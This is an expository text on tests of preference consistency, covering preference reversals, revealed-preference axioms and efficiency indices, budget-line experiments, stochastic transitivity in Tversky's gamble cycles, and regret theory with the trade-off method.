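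People's tendency to favour the unit they answer in doesn't explain every result. Pinto-Prades and colleagues also report a study by Gregory Fischer and Scott Hawkins (1993), who asked people about apartments that differed in rent and distance from campus. In direct choices, 55 per cent took the cheaper apartment. When people instead stated the rent that would make the two equally attractive, only 31 per cent of answers favoured the cheaper one, even though they were answering in money. Fischer and Hawkins think that people who choose go mainly by the attribute that matters most to them, here the rent, and that this effect outweighed the tendency to favour the unit of the answer. Because the strength of each effect is unknown, the theory can explain a result in either direction after the fact, the same weakness as a utility curve that gains a new point with every answer. The experiment does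 show that reversals can occur without risk, so the way people treat probabilities can't fully explain them.

A third account keeps the single utility function but treats it as imprecise. Take someone who likes an 80 per cent chance of €20 and a 20 per cent chance of €90 equally well, but isn't sure what either is worth in money. A sensible price for the first bet can't exceed €20, but a price for the second could be as high as €90. Pinto-Prades and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that any price from €10 to €16 seems right to this person for the first bet, and any price from €12 to €30 for the second. The second bet will then usually get the higher price, even though the person has no preference between them. When people answer in probabilities instead of money, the range is wider for the P-bet (the first bet here), so this account also predicts the reversal that Butler and Loomes found.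 In an experiment comparing standard gambles with direct choices about health, Pinto-Prades and colleagues found fewer reversals among people with more precise preferences.

The same experiment provides probably the best evidence that people construct at least part of their answers. In a standard gamble, respondents usually face a series of choices in which only the risk of death changes, and they soon notice that the questions are narrowing down to a single number. Pinto-Prades and colleagues hid this from some respondents by mixing the series together, asking one question about each illness in turn before returning to the first. Reversals became less common. Loss aversion and the misjudging of probabilities should affect a choice between an illness and a gamble in the same way whether or not respondents know what the question is for, so these biases alone should not produce the difference.

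Asking people only to make choices does not always prevent preference reversals, even though choices were very regular in the experiment by Loomes and Pogrebna. In *New evidence of preference reversals in health utility measurement*, Bleichrodt and Pinto-Prades (2009) found a reversal using only choices between states of health after a stroke. It appeared in both of their studies, each with a large representative sample of the Spanish population.

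## Spending choices under changing prices

Researchers who estimate the value of health states rely on hypothetical questions and on assumptions about the shape of the utility function. Economists who study consumers can avoid both by watching how a person spends a real budget as prices change and checking whether the purchases contradict one another. If the purchases are consistent, some utility function fits them all.

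### When purchases contradict each other

Suppose a shopper buys apples and bread. On the first day an apple costs 2 and a loaf costs 1, and the shopper buys 4 apples and 2 loaves, written (4,2). On the second day an apple costs 1 and a loaf costs 2, and the shopper buys (2,4). Each bundle costs 10. On the first day (2,4) would have cost only 2 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 8, so the shopper could have bought it and had money left for more food. If the shopper prefers more food to less, choosing (4,2) therefore shows a strict preference for it over (2,4). On the second day (4,2) would have cost 8, so by the same reasoning the shopper strictly prefers (2,4) to (4,2). No utility function that rises with the amount of food can represent both preferences.

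The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) extends this check to any number of purchases. It requires that if someone's purchases show, directly or through a chain of other purchases, that they like bundle A at least as much as bundle B, they never buy B when A would have been cheaper. In symbols, x_i is the bundle bought at prices p_i, and p_i·x_j is the cost of bundle x_j at those prices.

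x_i R⁰ x_j if p_i·x_j ≤ p_i·x_i (the person could afford x_j and bought x_i)

x_i P⁰ x_j if p_i·x_j < p_i·x_i (x_j would even have been cheaper)

x_i R x_j if a chain x_i R⁰ x_k R⁰ … R⁰ x_j connects them

GARP: if x_i R x_j, then not x_j P⁰ x_i

The chains matter only when there are three or more goods, because with two goods, anyone who violates GARP has made a pair of purchases that directly contradict each other.

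In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that satisfying this kind of condition is enough for a utility function to exist. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, give *Afriat's theorem* in its modern form. For any finite list of purchases, three statements are equivalent:

1. Some continuous, increasing and concave utility function u makes each purchase at least as good as everything the person could afford: u(x_i) ≥ u(x) whenever p_i·x ≤ p_i·x_i.
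2. There are numbers U_i and λ_i > 0, one pair for each purchase, such that U_i ≤ U_j + λ_j p_j·(x_i − x_j) for all i and j.
3. The purchases satisfy GARP.

In the second statement, U_i is the utility of bundle x_i, and λ_j is the utility of one more unit of money at the time of purchase j. The inequality means that U_i can exceed U_j by at most the extra cost of x_i over x_j at prices p_j, converted into utility by λ_j. For our shopper, the inequalities are U₁ ≤ U₂ − 2λ₂ and U₂ ≤ U₁ − 2λ₁. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

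A second shopper faces the same prices and buys (2,6) and then (6,2), again for 10 each. On each day the other bundle would have cost 14, so nothing contradicts anything. The numbers U₁ = U₂ = 0 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 satisfy the inequalities, and they lead to a utility function for a apples and b loaves:

u(a,b) = min(2a + b, a + 2b) − 10

Both bundles have a utility of 0, and no bundle the shopper could afford on either day has a higher utility. The inequalities also hold if U₁ = 0 and U₂ = 3, or if U₁ = 3 and U₂ = 0, so the two purchases don't determine which bundle the shopper prefers. Passing the test means that at least one utility function fits the purchases, and usually many do.

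### How bad a contradiction is

GARP is all or nothing, and long records of real choices almost always break it somewhere. *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior* reports a laboratory sample in which no subject satisfied it. Yet the typical subject had 59 violations, while simulated people who chose at random typically had more than 4,500. Economists therefore want to know how far someone is from passing, and most of them use Afriat's *critical cost efficiency index* (CCEI). For a number e between 0 and 1, they count a bundle as affordable only if it costs no more than the fraction e of what the person spent:

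x_i R⁰(e) x_j if p_i·x_j ≤ e × p_i·x_i

P⁰ shrinks in the same way. The index is the largest e at which no contradiction remains. At e = 0.9, our first shopper's budgets count as 9 and the rejected bundles cost 8, so the contradiction remains. At e = 0.8, the budgets count as 8 and neither rejected bundle is cheaper, so the contradiction disappears. The first shopper's index is therefore 0.8, and the second shopper's is 1. The usual interpretation of 0.8 is that the shopper wasted up to 20 per cent of the budget through inconsistent choices.

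One large contradiction can pull the index down further than dozens of small ones. Some researchers therefore also report the *Houtman–Maks index*, the largest number of a person's choices that are consistent with each other. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out a different problem: when there are ties, the index can be 1 even though the choices violate GARP. Suppose a shopper buys (4,2) at prices (2,1) one day and (3,4) at prices (1,2) the next. On the first day, the shopper spent 10, and (3,4) would also have cost 10. On the second day, the shopper spent 11, and (4,2) would have cost 8. These choices violate GARP, but any cut to the first budget, however small, removes the violation, so the index is 1.

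### Budget-line experiments

In an experiment, researchers can set the prices and see every choice. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) had 1,182 adults from a representative Dutch panel divide points between a blue and a red account in 25 rounds. In each round, a computer drew a random straight line on a graph, and the subject chose a split by clicking somewhere on the line. If the line ran from 100 blue points to 50 red points, for example, each red point cost two blue ones, and a subject could take 40 blue and 30 red. The computer then picked one account with equal chances, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, it picked one round to pay out, at 25 cents a point.

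The median index was 0.930, but a tenth of the subjects scored below 0.676. Choi and colleagues found that, on average, 22 of a subject's 25 choices were consistent with each other. There is no natural cutoff for calling someone consistent, but the economist Hal Varian suggested 0.95, which 45.2 per cent of the subjects exceeded. In an earlier laboratory version with 50 lines, 60 of 93 students and staff at Berkeley exceeded 0.95, even though the extra lines gave them more chances to contradict themselves.

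In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in supermarkets in southern China. All 1,055 participants saw the same 22 budget lines, with 11 options on each. The researchers also had two years of each participant's supermarket purchase records, and treated each month's spending on meat and vegetables as one choice from a budget.

| Choices | People | Budgets per person | Average index | No violations | Random choosers |
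|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, online experiment | 1,182 | 25 | 0.881 | 22.8% | Average index of 0.659 |
| Chen and colleagues, experiment | 1,055 | 22 | 0.941 | 28.2% | 1.5% above 0.9 |
| Chen and colleagues, supermarket purchases | 1,055 | 24 | 0.946 | 15.5% | 6.2% above 0.9 |

In each study, real people were far more consistent than the random choosers. The studies used different budget lines, so the Dutch and Chinese averages in the table are not directly comparable.

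The task is harder with three accounts. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a 2014 experiment in which 154 subjects each made 50 such choices. Only 20 subjects (13 per cent) satisfied GARP exactly.

### Would a careless person pass?

In the two-day shopping example, a violation requires buying more than 3⅓ apples on the first day and more than 3⅓ loaves on the second. Someone who picks a random point on each budget line does each of these a third of the time and both a ninth of the time, so they pass the test eight times out of nine. Passing on only two budgets is therefore very weak evidence of consistent preferences.

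Adding goods makes this worse. In an example with two other budgets, Crawford and Tian find that 82 per cent of the possible pairs of choices satisfy GARP when there are two goods, and about 95 per cent when there are three. They prove that for a fixed number of purchases, if relative prices keep varying but stay within limits, this share approaches 100 per cent exponentially fast as the number of goods grows. Shoppers violate GARP only if they shift enough of their spending towards particular goods, which rarely happens when someone splits a budget at random over hundreds of products. A household that buys hundreds of products in a few months will therefore almost certainly pass, however carelessly it shops. Sorting the products into two categories, as Chen and colleagues did, makes the test somewhat harder to pass, but it assumes that people have stable preferences over "meat" and "vegetables"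 as whole categories.

Experimenters answer the objection by offering many budgets that cross one another and by simulating careless people. The share of these simulated people who violate GARP is the *power* of the test. Twenty-five budget lines form 300 pairs, and every simulated random chooser in the Dutch study violated GARP at least once. Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (*On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, 2022) asked people to share money with their best friend at changing exchange rates, then simulated participants by resampling the real participants' choices. With 20 questions, 91.8 per cent of the simulated participants violated GARP, and with 40 questions more than 99.9 per cent did.

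A test with high power can catch subjects who choose at random, but not those who carelessly follow a consistent rule. A subject who puts every point in the blue account, whatever its price, has an index of 1. Only 29 of the 1,182 Dutch subjects almost always chose the same end of the line, but others may have used subtler rules of thumb. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that people may cope with a complicated task by following a simple rule, and that their choices may then not reflect their own preferences. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* stresses that passing doesn't require reasoning either. The worms in that study chose their food as if they were maximising utility.

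To interpret middling scores, Choi and colleagues also simulated subjects who have a utility function but make mistakes, and who are less likely to make mistakes that lose them more utility. These subjects' scores range from those of a random chooser to nearly 1, depending on how precisely they choose. A score of 0.9 is therefore compatible with a subject following a single ranking slightly imprecisely, but it doesn't prove this.

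### What a pass covers

Passing a powerful test is good evidence that a person has one ranking, but only over the goods in the test. *For Love or Reward?* describes an experiment in which people could give money to their parents or to strangers. Their violations of consistency were small when the researchers treated the two kinds of gift as separate goods, but much more severe when they pooled them. This is the problem of describing outcomes again, since the same people look consistent or inconsistent depending on which gifts count as the same.

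A person's index score in one session is also a limited guide to their score in another. When Nitsch and colleagues gave people the same task twice, the agreement between their two scores was only 0.28 to 0.63 (1 is perfect agreement). They attribute this mainly to how little people differ, since most are fairly consistent, rather than to measurement error. The scores are therefore better evidence about a group than about differences between its members. Choi and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation higher index went with 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, and took the index to reflect a general ability to make good decisions. But Chen and colleagues found no correlation between a shopper's index in the experiment and in the supermarket, so if the index does reflect such an ability, that ability doesn't carry over to buying meat and vegetables.

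GARP does not test expected utility. In the Dutch experiment both accounts were equally likely to pay, so 40 blue and 30 red points are the same gamble as 30 blue and 40 red. Suppose our first shopper's apples and loaves are points in two such accounts. By buying (4,2) at prices (2,1), the shopper pays 10 for an even chance of 4 or 2, when (2,4) offered the same chance for 8. Nobody who likes money and maximises expected utility would do this, but a single purchase can't violate GARP. To detect such choices, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of every choice to the data, with the accounts and their prices swapped. The average index fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

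When some probabilities are unknown, choices can also satisfy GARP without fitting any expected utility function. In the experiment that Dembo and colleagues reanalysed, the second account paid with a probability of one third, and subjects knew only that the first and third accounts shared the other two thirds. Suppose someone buys (3,4,1) at prices (1,2,3), and (1,4,3) at prices (3,2,1). Each purchase costs 14 and the other would have cost 18, so GARP holds. In the first purchase, swapping the amounts in the first two accounts would give (4,3,1) for only 13. An expected-utility maximiser would turn that down only if the first account were less likely to pay than the second, so the first account's probability must be below one third. By the same argument, the second purchase implies that the third account's probability is below one third. But these two probabilities have to add up to two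 thirds, so no expected utility function fits. People who dislike unknown odds can easily choose this way.

None of the 154 subjects satisfied expected utility exactly, and only 28.6 per cent had an index above 0.9 for it. The share above 0.9 rose to 68.2 per cent when Dembo and colleagues required only a utility function that treats the two uncertain accounts alike and respects the known odds. Echenique, Imai and Saito, in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, likewise found that most subjects' choices fitted some utility function but not expected utility, whatever probabilities the subject was assumed to hold. This difference in fit is at least partly due to the odds being unknown. In a version of the three-account experiment with known odds, replacing expected utility with any utility function that still ruled out clearly worse gambles improved the fit only modestly for most subjects.

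Fixed weights can fail to explain the choices of someone who passes the test perfectly. If an apple and a loaf each had a fixed value, a shopper would spend the whole budget on whichever gave more value for money, and would buy both only when the ratio of their values equalled the ratio of their prices. Our second shopper buys both when apples cost twice as much as bread and also when they cost half as much. No fixed weights on the two amounts can explain both choices, but the function with the minimum does.

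The index doesn't test whether a single reward function can represent several people, because researchers compute it separately for each person. If two different people had each made one of our first shopper's two purchases, both would have passed, but no single utility function would have fitted both purchases. Even if all 1,182 Dutch subjects had scored 1, each could have had a different utility function.

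## Repeated choices between gambles

Budget experiments usually show each budget only once, so a contradiction between two purchases could be a one-time mistake. Psychologists who study gambles therefore ask the same person the same question many times. If a person kept choosing in a cycle, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, no single ranking could represent those choices. But hardly anyone gives the same answer every time, and researchers who dispute whether people have such cycles mostly disagree about how to interpret the changing answers.

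### Five gambles a small step apart

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce cycles of preference, starting from a rule of thumb that sounds sensible. An employer thinks intelligence matters far more than experience, but knows that IQ tests are imprecise. If two applicants' scores differ by more than 3 points, the employer picks the one with the higher score, and otherwise the one with more experience. Such a rule is called a *lexicographic semiorder*. Suppose A has an IQ of 120 and six years of experience, B has 123 and four, and C has 126 and two. The employer prefers A to B and B to C because of experience, but C to A because of IQ.

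Tversky then designed five gambles that might tempt people to choose in this way.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The cards showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so small differences in chance were hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to ignore these differences when comparing neighbouring gambles and choose the one with the larger prize. But he expected the same people to notice the larger difference in chance between a and e, and to choose the gamble with the better chance.

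He screened 18 Harvard students and kept the eight whose answers leaned this way. Each came in once a week for five weeks and chose 20 times between each pair of the five gambles. Other gambles came up in between to make earlier answers harder to remember. The students had to pick one gamble every time, even if they had no preference, and at the end of each session they played one of their picks for money.

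The first student chose a over b 75 per cent of the time, b over c 85 per cent, c over d 80 per cent and d over e 85 per cent. By transitivity this student should prefer a to e, but the student chose e over a 85 per cent of the time. Six of the eight students had a cycle in their majority choices, always in the direction Tversky had predicted, and his statistical test rejected a single ranking for five of them. In an interview, one student said that he went by the prize when the difference between the gambles was small and by the probability when it was big. He didn't think this could lead to cycles, but wasn't sure.

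A person can choose like the first student without ignoring any information. Suppose they compare gambles one feature at a time. For gambles k steps apart in the table, the better chance scores k² points and the larger prize scores 2.5k points. The larger prize scores more points at one step (2.5 to 1) and two steps (5 to 4), while the better chance scores more at three steps (9 to 7.5) and four steps (16 to 10). This rule agrees with the first student's majority choice in all ten pairs.

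Tversky proved that when options have three or more features, people who compare them feature by feature and add up the advantages can avoid cycles only if every difference counts in proportion to its size. Adding up proportional differences gives the same result as scoring each option separately with a weighted sum, so people who compare this way can have a single ranking only if their weights are fixed.

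The experiment shows that cycles can occur, but not how common they are, since Tversky chose both the gambles and the students to produce cycles. The results also depended on how the gambles were spaced. Among 36 other students who answered a shorter version, 13 showed the predicted pattern with the original gambles, compared with 6 when the steps in probability were larger and 8 when the steps in the prize were smaller.

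### What changing answers could mean

Let P(AB) be the probability that a person chooses A over B. Three common conditions on these probabilities express transitivity, and each belongs to a different model of noise.

| Condition | What it requires | Model of noise |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | If P(AB) ≥ ½ and P(BC) ≥ ½, then P(AC) ≥ ½ | One fixed ranking, with errors on any question at most half the time |
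| Strong stochastic transitivity | If P(AB) ≥ ½ and P(BC) ≥ ½, then P(AC) is at least as large as both | Fixed scores, with errors that become rarer as the gap between two scores grows |
| Triangle inequality | P(AB) + P(BC) − P(AC) ≤ 1 | A ranking that may change from one choice to the next, with no errors |

Tversky tested the weak condition. The strong one follows from the Bradley–Terry model and similar models. The triangle inequality follows from the *mixture model*, in which a person has several possible rankings, each with some probability, and always chooses according to the current one. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, describe the weak condition as assuming fixed preferences with noisy answers, and the mixture model as assuming varying preferences with exact answers.

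The triangle inequality holds because whenever the ranking of the moment puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C. The probability that at least one of the first two comparisons goes the other way is at most (1 − P(AB)) + (1 − P(BC)). In all other cases A is above C, so P(AC) is at least P(AB) + P(BC) − 1.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, tell a story in which these conditions disagree. A supervisor meets her student three times a week and always picks whichever meeting place is closer to the class she has just taught. On Mondays her ranking of three places is ABC, on Wednesdays BCA and on Fridays CAB. If the student's offers are spread evenly over the week, she chooses A over B two times in three (on Mondays and Fridays). She also chooses B over C two times in three, and C over A two times in three. Her majority choices form a cycle,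 so no fixed ranking fits them and weak stochastic transitivity fails. But every ranking she uses is transitive, and the triangle inequality holds, if only just:

2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1

A second supervisor chooses A over B 90 per cent of the time, B over C 90 per cent, and A over C 70 per cent. The majority choices fit the ranking ABC, so this supervisor satisfies weak stochastic transitivity. But no mixture of rankings can produce these answers, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which exceeds the limit of 1 for any such mixture. A fixed ranking can produce them if the supervisor makes frequent errors on the third question.

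Neither supervisor satisfies the strong condition, so the Bradley–Terry model fits neither of them. Anyone who satisfies it also satisfies the other two, but the reverse is not true. Evidence that people pass the triangle inequality is therefore evidence only that they have some ranking at each moment. An engineer who fits one fixed reward to all of a person's comparisons assumes much more than that. For the first supervisor, a reward that depended on the day of the week would work, just as a reward that depended on yesterday's dinner did for the diner who wanted variety. Such a reward helps only if the engineer can observe what changes the ranking.

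### Testing the triangle inequality

When Regenwetter and colleagues applied the triangle inequality to the 1969 data, six of the eight students violated it somewhere, but only one violation was statistically significant. The first student chose a over c 70 per cent of the time, c over e 60 per cent and a over e 15 per cent, which gives 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15, above the limit of 1. With 20 answers per pair, one different answer on each of the three pairs would have brought the sum down to 1. Allowing for all the inequalities at once, chance would produce violations as serious as this student's about a third of the time.

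The case against a fixed ranking is also weaker than it first appeared. Tversky's test used a standard statistical distribution that doesn't apply when the conditions being tested are inequalities. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne redid the test with the correct distribution in 1985, and only one student's violation of weak stochastic transitivity remained significant. A 2005 Bayesian analysis again favoured Tversky's conclusion, though Regenwetter and colleagues object that it left out mixture models.

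They also ran a new experiment with 18 unscreened students at the University of Illinois. One set of gambles was Tversky's, with the prizes raised to between $22.40 and $28.00 to allow for inflation. In a second set, every gamble paid $8.80 on average, and in a third, the prizes were gift certificates for goods such as coffee and film rentals. Each student chose 20 times between every pair of gambles in each set. Only one student violated the triangle inequality significantly, and did so in both cash sets. That makes 2 violations in 54 tests, when chance alone would produce two or three at the 5 per cent level.

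To check the test's power, the researchers simulated answers from 1,000 randomly chosen sets of probabilities that violate the inequality, and the test detected 76.6 per cent of them. This is an average over violations of every kind and size, so it is a poor guide to the chance of detecting mild cycles like the first student's. The test also can't detect people who choose at random. Someone who tosses a coin for every answer passes easily, because 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 is only 0.5. Regenwetter and colleagues tried to discourage coin-tossing by mixing in pairs in which one gamble was much better. They also acknowledge that some mixture of intransitive preferences might fit their data.

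This weakness matters most for people whose answers vary a lot. In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, Yu, Dana and Kable (2022) tested 13 people with damage to a part of the frontal lobe that helps to assess value, 10 people with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe and 20 healthy people. Participants chose between pairs of artworks, chocolate bars or gambles, and saw each pair 15 times. None of the 13 violated the triangle inequality significantly in any category, although they produced more cycles than healthy people (9.9 against 5.7 per cent) on separate questions asked only once. Yu, Dana and Kable conclude that the preferences of these 13 people are transitive but change often. But the closer someone's answers are to an even split, the easier the inequality is to satisfy, so the result is weaker evidence for transitivity than it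 seems. Five of the other 30 participants violated the inequality when choosing between gambles, compared with the one or two expected by chance.

Yu and colleagues included the one-off questions only for comparison with earlier studies, because a count of cycles is a poor measure of how far someone's preferences are from a ranking. Regenwetter and colleagues show this with a person who prefers larger numbers to smaller ones, from 0 to 101, with a single exception. Preferring 0 to 2 creates one cycle, while preferring 0 to 101 creates a hundred, although only one preference is out of place in either case. Such counts are still in use, and Pfefferle, Talbot and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals*, propose an "intransitivity ratio" as one of two checks on rankings built from the choices of people, mice and macaques.

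### Sorting people by the kind of noise

Counting cycles also gave misleading results in the brain-imaging study that Brown and colleagues re-examined. Thirty people had each chosen 20 times between each pair of five gambles, and an index had classified 18 as intransitive. Brown and colleagues instead calculated *Bayes factors*, which measure how many times more probable a person's answers are under one model than under another. They compared each model with one that puts no limits on the choice probabilities, and counted a factor above about 3.2 as strong evidence.

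| Best model | People |
|---|---|
| One fixed ranking with errors | 8 |
| A changing transitive ranking | 6 |
| A model that allows cycles | 7 |
| Not enough evidence to decide | 9 |

The fourteen people in the first two rows all count as transitive, but a reward function would represent some of them better than others. A fixed utility function can represent the ranking of the eight, whatever the pattern of their errors. For the six, it would at best describe one of several rankings that they switch between. The results also do not rule out cyclic preferences. The Bayes factors count strongly against both transitive models for eight of the 30 people, including two whom Brown and colleagues left unclassified.

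Ranyard and Taylor's *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* reviews six replications of Tversky's gambling task and reports that many people violated weak stochastic transitivity in the predicted way. A simplified version of Tversky's model, in which people compare gambles feature by feature, fitted most people's choices very well. These violations are evidence against a fixed ranking of the gambles, but a ranking that changes over time could also produce them.

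### Health outcomes designed to produce cycles

The methods for valuing health states assume transitivity, and the preference reversals that researchers have found with those methods could be a sign of cycles. Schmidt and Stolpe (2011), in *Transitivity in health utility measurement*, looked for such cycles among economics students in Kiel. They described three possible futures:

| Future | Risk of immediate death | Further years of life if you survive | Days with migraine per week |
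|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 15 | 1 |
| B | 33% | 20 | 0 |
| C | 13% | 30 | 2 |

Someone who picks whichever future is better on more of the three attributes will have cyclic preferences. They will choose B over A because it is better on years and migraine, C over B because it is better on risk and years, and A over C because it is better on risk and migraine. A second set of three futures had the same property.

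Each of the 98 students in the main experiment made all six choices once, some at the beginning of a class and the rest at the end, so that they couldn't check one answer against another. Six students gave cyclical answers for the first set and eight for the second. Only one of the six cycles and two of the eight went in the direction that counting attributes predicts.

Nobody answered a question twice, so Schmidt and Stolpe couldn't measure errors directly. Many earlier studies had treated cycles as genuine if one direction was much more common than the other. But errors can also cause this imbalance, if more people have rankings that a single error turns into one cycle than rankings that it turns into the other. So Schmidt and Stolpe ran a pretest with 40 students and adjusted the futures until the two groups of rankings were about equally common. The remaining difference in how often the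 two cycles occurred was not significant.

The experiment is good evidence that these students didn't choose by counting attributes, but weaker evidence against other sources of cycles. In the first set, any two futures differed by at least five years of life and 13 percentage points of risk, so a person who ignores small differences, as Tversky's employer does, would have had few to ignore. The second set had one clearly small difference in risk, 3 percentage points between two of its futures.

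### Cycles that come back

Choice probabilities can also hide cycles. Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A a third of the time, has the reverse cycle another third, and ranks the options ABC the remaining third. This person chooses A over B, B over C and A over C with probability two thirds each. All three conditions hold, even though the person's preferences are cyclical two thirds of the time. Birnbaum (2020) uses this example in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* to argue that researchers should look at whole patterns of answers and check whether the same pattern recurs.

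The *true and error model* does this by assuming that each person has a true preference on each question, which may or may not form a ranking, and answers each question wrongly with some probability. Suppose every error rate is 10 per cent. Someone whose true ranking differs from a given cycle on one of three questions shows that cycle in 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 8 per cent, of rounds, and in two successive rounds less than 1 per cent of the time. Someone who truly has the cycle shows it in 0.9³, or 73 per cent, of rounds, and in two successive rounds 53 per cent of the time.

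The model assumes that true preferences stay the same in both rounds. By contrast, Birnbaum (2011) points out in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* that the approach of Regenwetter and colleagues assumes people draw at random from their mixture of preferences on every choice. He cites evidence that people's successive answers are not independent in this way.

The data he reanalysed come from an experiment with 100 people. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, built eleven sets of three gambles, based on a mathematical paradox about which gamble is likely to pay more. In their fourth set, all amounts were in pounds and each had a one-in-three chance:

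X = (15, 15, 3), Y = (10, 10, 10), Z = (27, 5, 5)

X pays more than Y with probability 2/3, Y pays more than Z with probability 2/3, and Z pays more than X with probability 5/9. Someone who always picks the gamble that is more likely to pay more therefore prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

Of the 100 people, 59 gave cyclical answers to this set in the first round and 60 did in the second. That is more than transitive preferences can easily explain. If people have fixed scores and strong stochastic transitivity holds, at most 25 per cent of answer patterns can be cyclical. A changing ranking can produce a cycle in a given direction at most 8 times in 27, or about 30 per cent of the time. The first supervisor would produce cycles at that rate if she drew a new ranking for each question. A fixed ranking with arbitrary errors could reach 50 per cent, but only for someone who never errs on two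 of the questions and guesses on the third.

All 59 participants who gave a cycle in the first round did so in the opposite direction to the likely-winner rule. They preferred the certain £10 to X, Z to the certain £10, and X to Z, as regret theory predicts. Twenty-six of them gave the same cycle again in the second round. Birnbaum estimates that 51 per cent of participants truly had this cycle for the fourth set, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 40 to 62 per cent. His estimates for two other sets are 34 and 38 per cent, and the average over all eleven sets is 18 per cent.

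This is the strongest evidence here that cycles can be more than noise, though it comes mainly from three sets of gambles that the experimenters designed to produce cycles. The exact percentages are uncertain because the true and error model fits the answers to the fourth set badly. Between the two rounds, participants also ranked the three gambles in every set, which may have changed their preferences. The ranking task could not reveal a cycle, because any ranking is transitive.

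## Measuring regret and the cycles it predicts

Butler and Pogrebna showed everyone in their experiment the same eleven sets of gambles. But amounts that produce a cycle in one person may produce none in another, so a low count of cycles could just mean that the experimenter picked the wrong amounts. An experimenter could instead measure each person first and then build gambles that should produce a cycle in that person. This requires a theory that predicts exactly where the cycles will be, such as regret theory.

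### How comparing state by state allows cycles

David Bell, in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, and the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden each proposed a version of regret theory in 1982. A *state* is one way in which an uncertain event can turn out, and a gamble pays some amount in each state. Suppose you receive x in a state where the gamble you rejected would have paid y. In one common version of the theory, you get the utility u(x) plus a term R(u(x) − u(y)), which is negative if you regret your choice and positive if you are glad of it. Had you chosen the other way, you would have got u(y) + R(u(y) − u(x)). Writing d for u(x) − u(y), the advantage of the first choice in that state is

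Q(d) = d + R(d) − R(−d)

Reversing the two gambles only changes the sign, so Q(−d) = −Q(d). To compare gamble A with gamble B, the person multiplies the advantage in each state by the probability of the state and adds up the results:

A ≽ B if and only if p₁Q(u(a₁) − u(b₁)) + … + pₙQ(u(aₙ) − u(bₙ)) ≥ 0

If Q is a straight line, this is expected utility. If Q is convex for positive differences, a difference twice as large counts more than twice as much, and economists call the person *regret averse*. Suppose Q(d) = d^1.5 and each euro is worth one unit of utility. A lottery ticket costs €1 and has a 10 per cent chance of paying €10. Buying it leaves the person €9 better off with probability 0.1 and €1 worse off with probability 0.9. Since 9^1.5 = 27, buying scores 0.1 × 27 = 2.7 and not buying scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the person buys the ticket. Insurance that costs €1 and covers a 10 per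 cent chance of losing €10 gives the same numbers, so the person buys that too. With a straight Q, the person would be indifferent both times.

Sugden (1993), in *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory*, derives a form of the theory from axioms much like those behind expected utility, but drops transitivity and strengthens some of the others. As in expected utility, if two gambles pay the same in some state, the size of that payment doesn't affect the choice between them, because the difference there is zero. But the theory values a gamble only by its advantage over a particular alternative, not on its own. Describing outcomes more fully doesn't change this. "€20 when the other gamble would have paid €50" can have a utility, but it is an outcome of a pair of gambles, so a reward function that used it would need the rejected option as an input.

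Peter Fishburn's *skew-symmetric bilinear utility*, also from 1982, resembles regret theory but applies to probability distributions. It compares every possible payment x from one gamble with every possible payment y from the other, and weights each comparison by the product of their probabilities:

A ≽ B if and only if the sum of p(x) × q(y) × φ(x,y) over all x and y is at least 0

"Skew-symmetric" means that φ(x,y) = −φ(y,x). The two theories make different predictions when gambles offer the same chance of each payoff but pay out in different states. Suppose three states are equally likely, and one gamble pays utilities of 0, 1 and 3 in them, while another pays 1, 3 and 0. In Fishburn's theory, the person must be indifferent. In regret theory with Q(d) = d^1.5, the person prefers the first gamble, because its advantage of 3 in the third state is weighted at 3^1.5 ≈ 5.20, while its disadvantages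 of 1 and 2 in the other states are weighted at 1 + 2.83 = 3.83 in total.

### The trade-off method

The usual methods of measuring preferences start by giving each option a number, which assumes a transitivity that regret theory does not require. *A Quantitative Measurement of Regret Theory* (Bleichrodt, Cillo and Diecidue, 2010) measured the theory with the *trade-off method*, which Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe had developed in 1996 for people who distort probabilities. The study tested 55 students in Barcelona and excluded one who did not understand the task.

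In the first question, one gamble paid €20 with a probability of one third and €16 otherwise. The other paid x₁ with a probability of one third and €11 otherwise. A computer varied x₁ over a series of choices until it had narrowed down the amount at which the student was indifferent. Suppose this was €35. By the formula above,

⅓ × Q(u(35) − u(20)) = ⅔ × Q(u(16) − u(11))

The computer then replaced the €20 with €35 and looked for the next amount, x₂, in the same way. The right-hand side is unchanged, so Q(u(x₂) − u(35)) = Q(u(35) − u(20)). Because Q always rises, the two utility differences must be equal, whatever the shape of Q. Repeating this gives a *standard sequence*, amounts of money x₀ to x₅ equally spaced in utility. The averages were €20, €34.60, €47.80, €62.10, €76.80 and €93.30, so for the group as a whole, utility was close to proportional to money.

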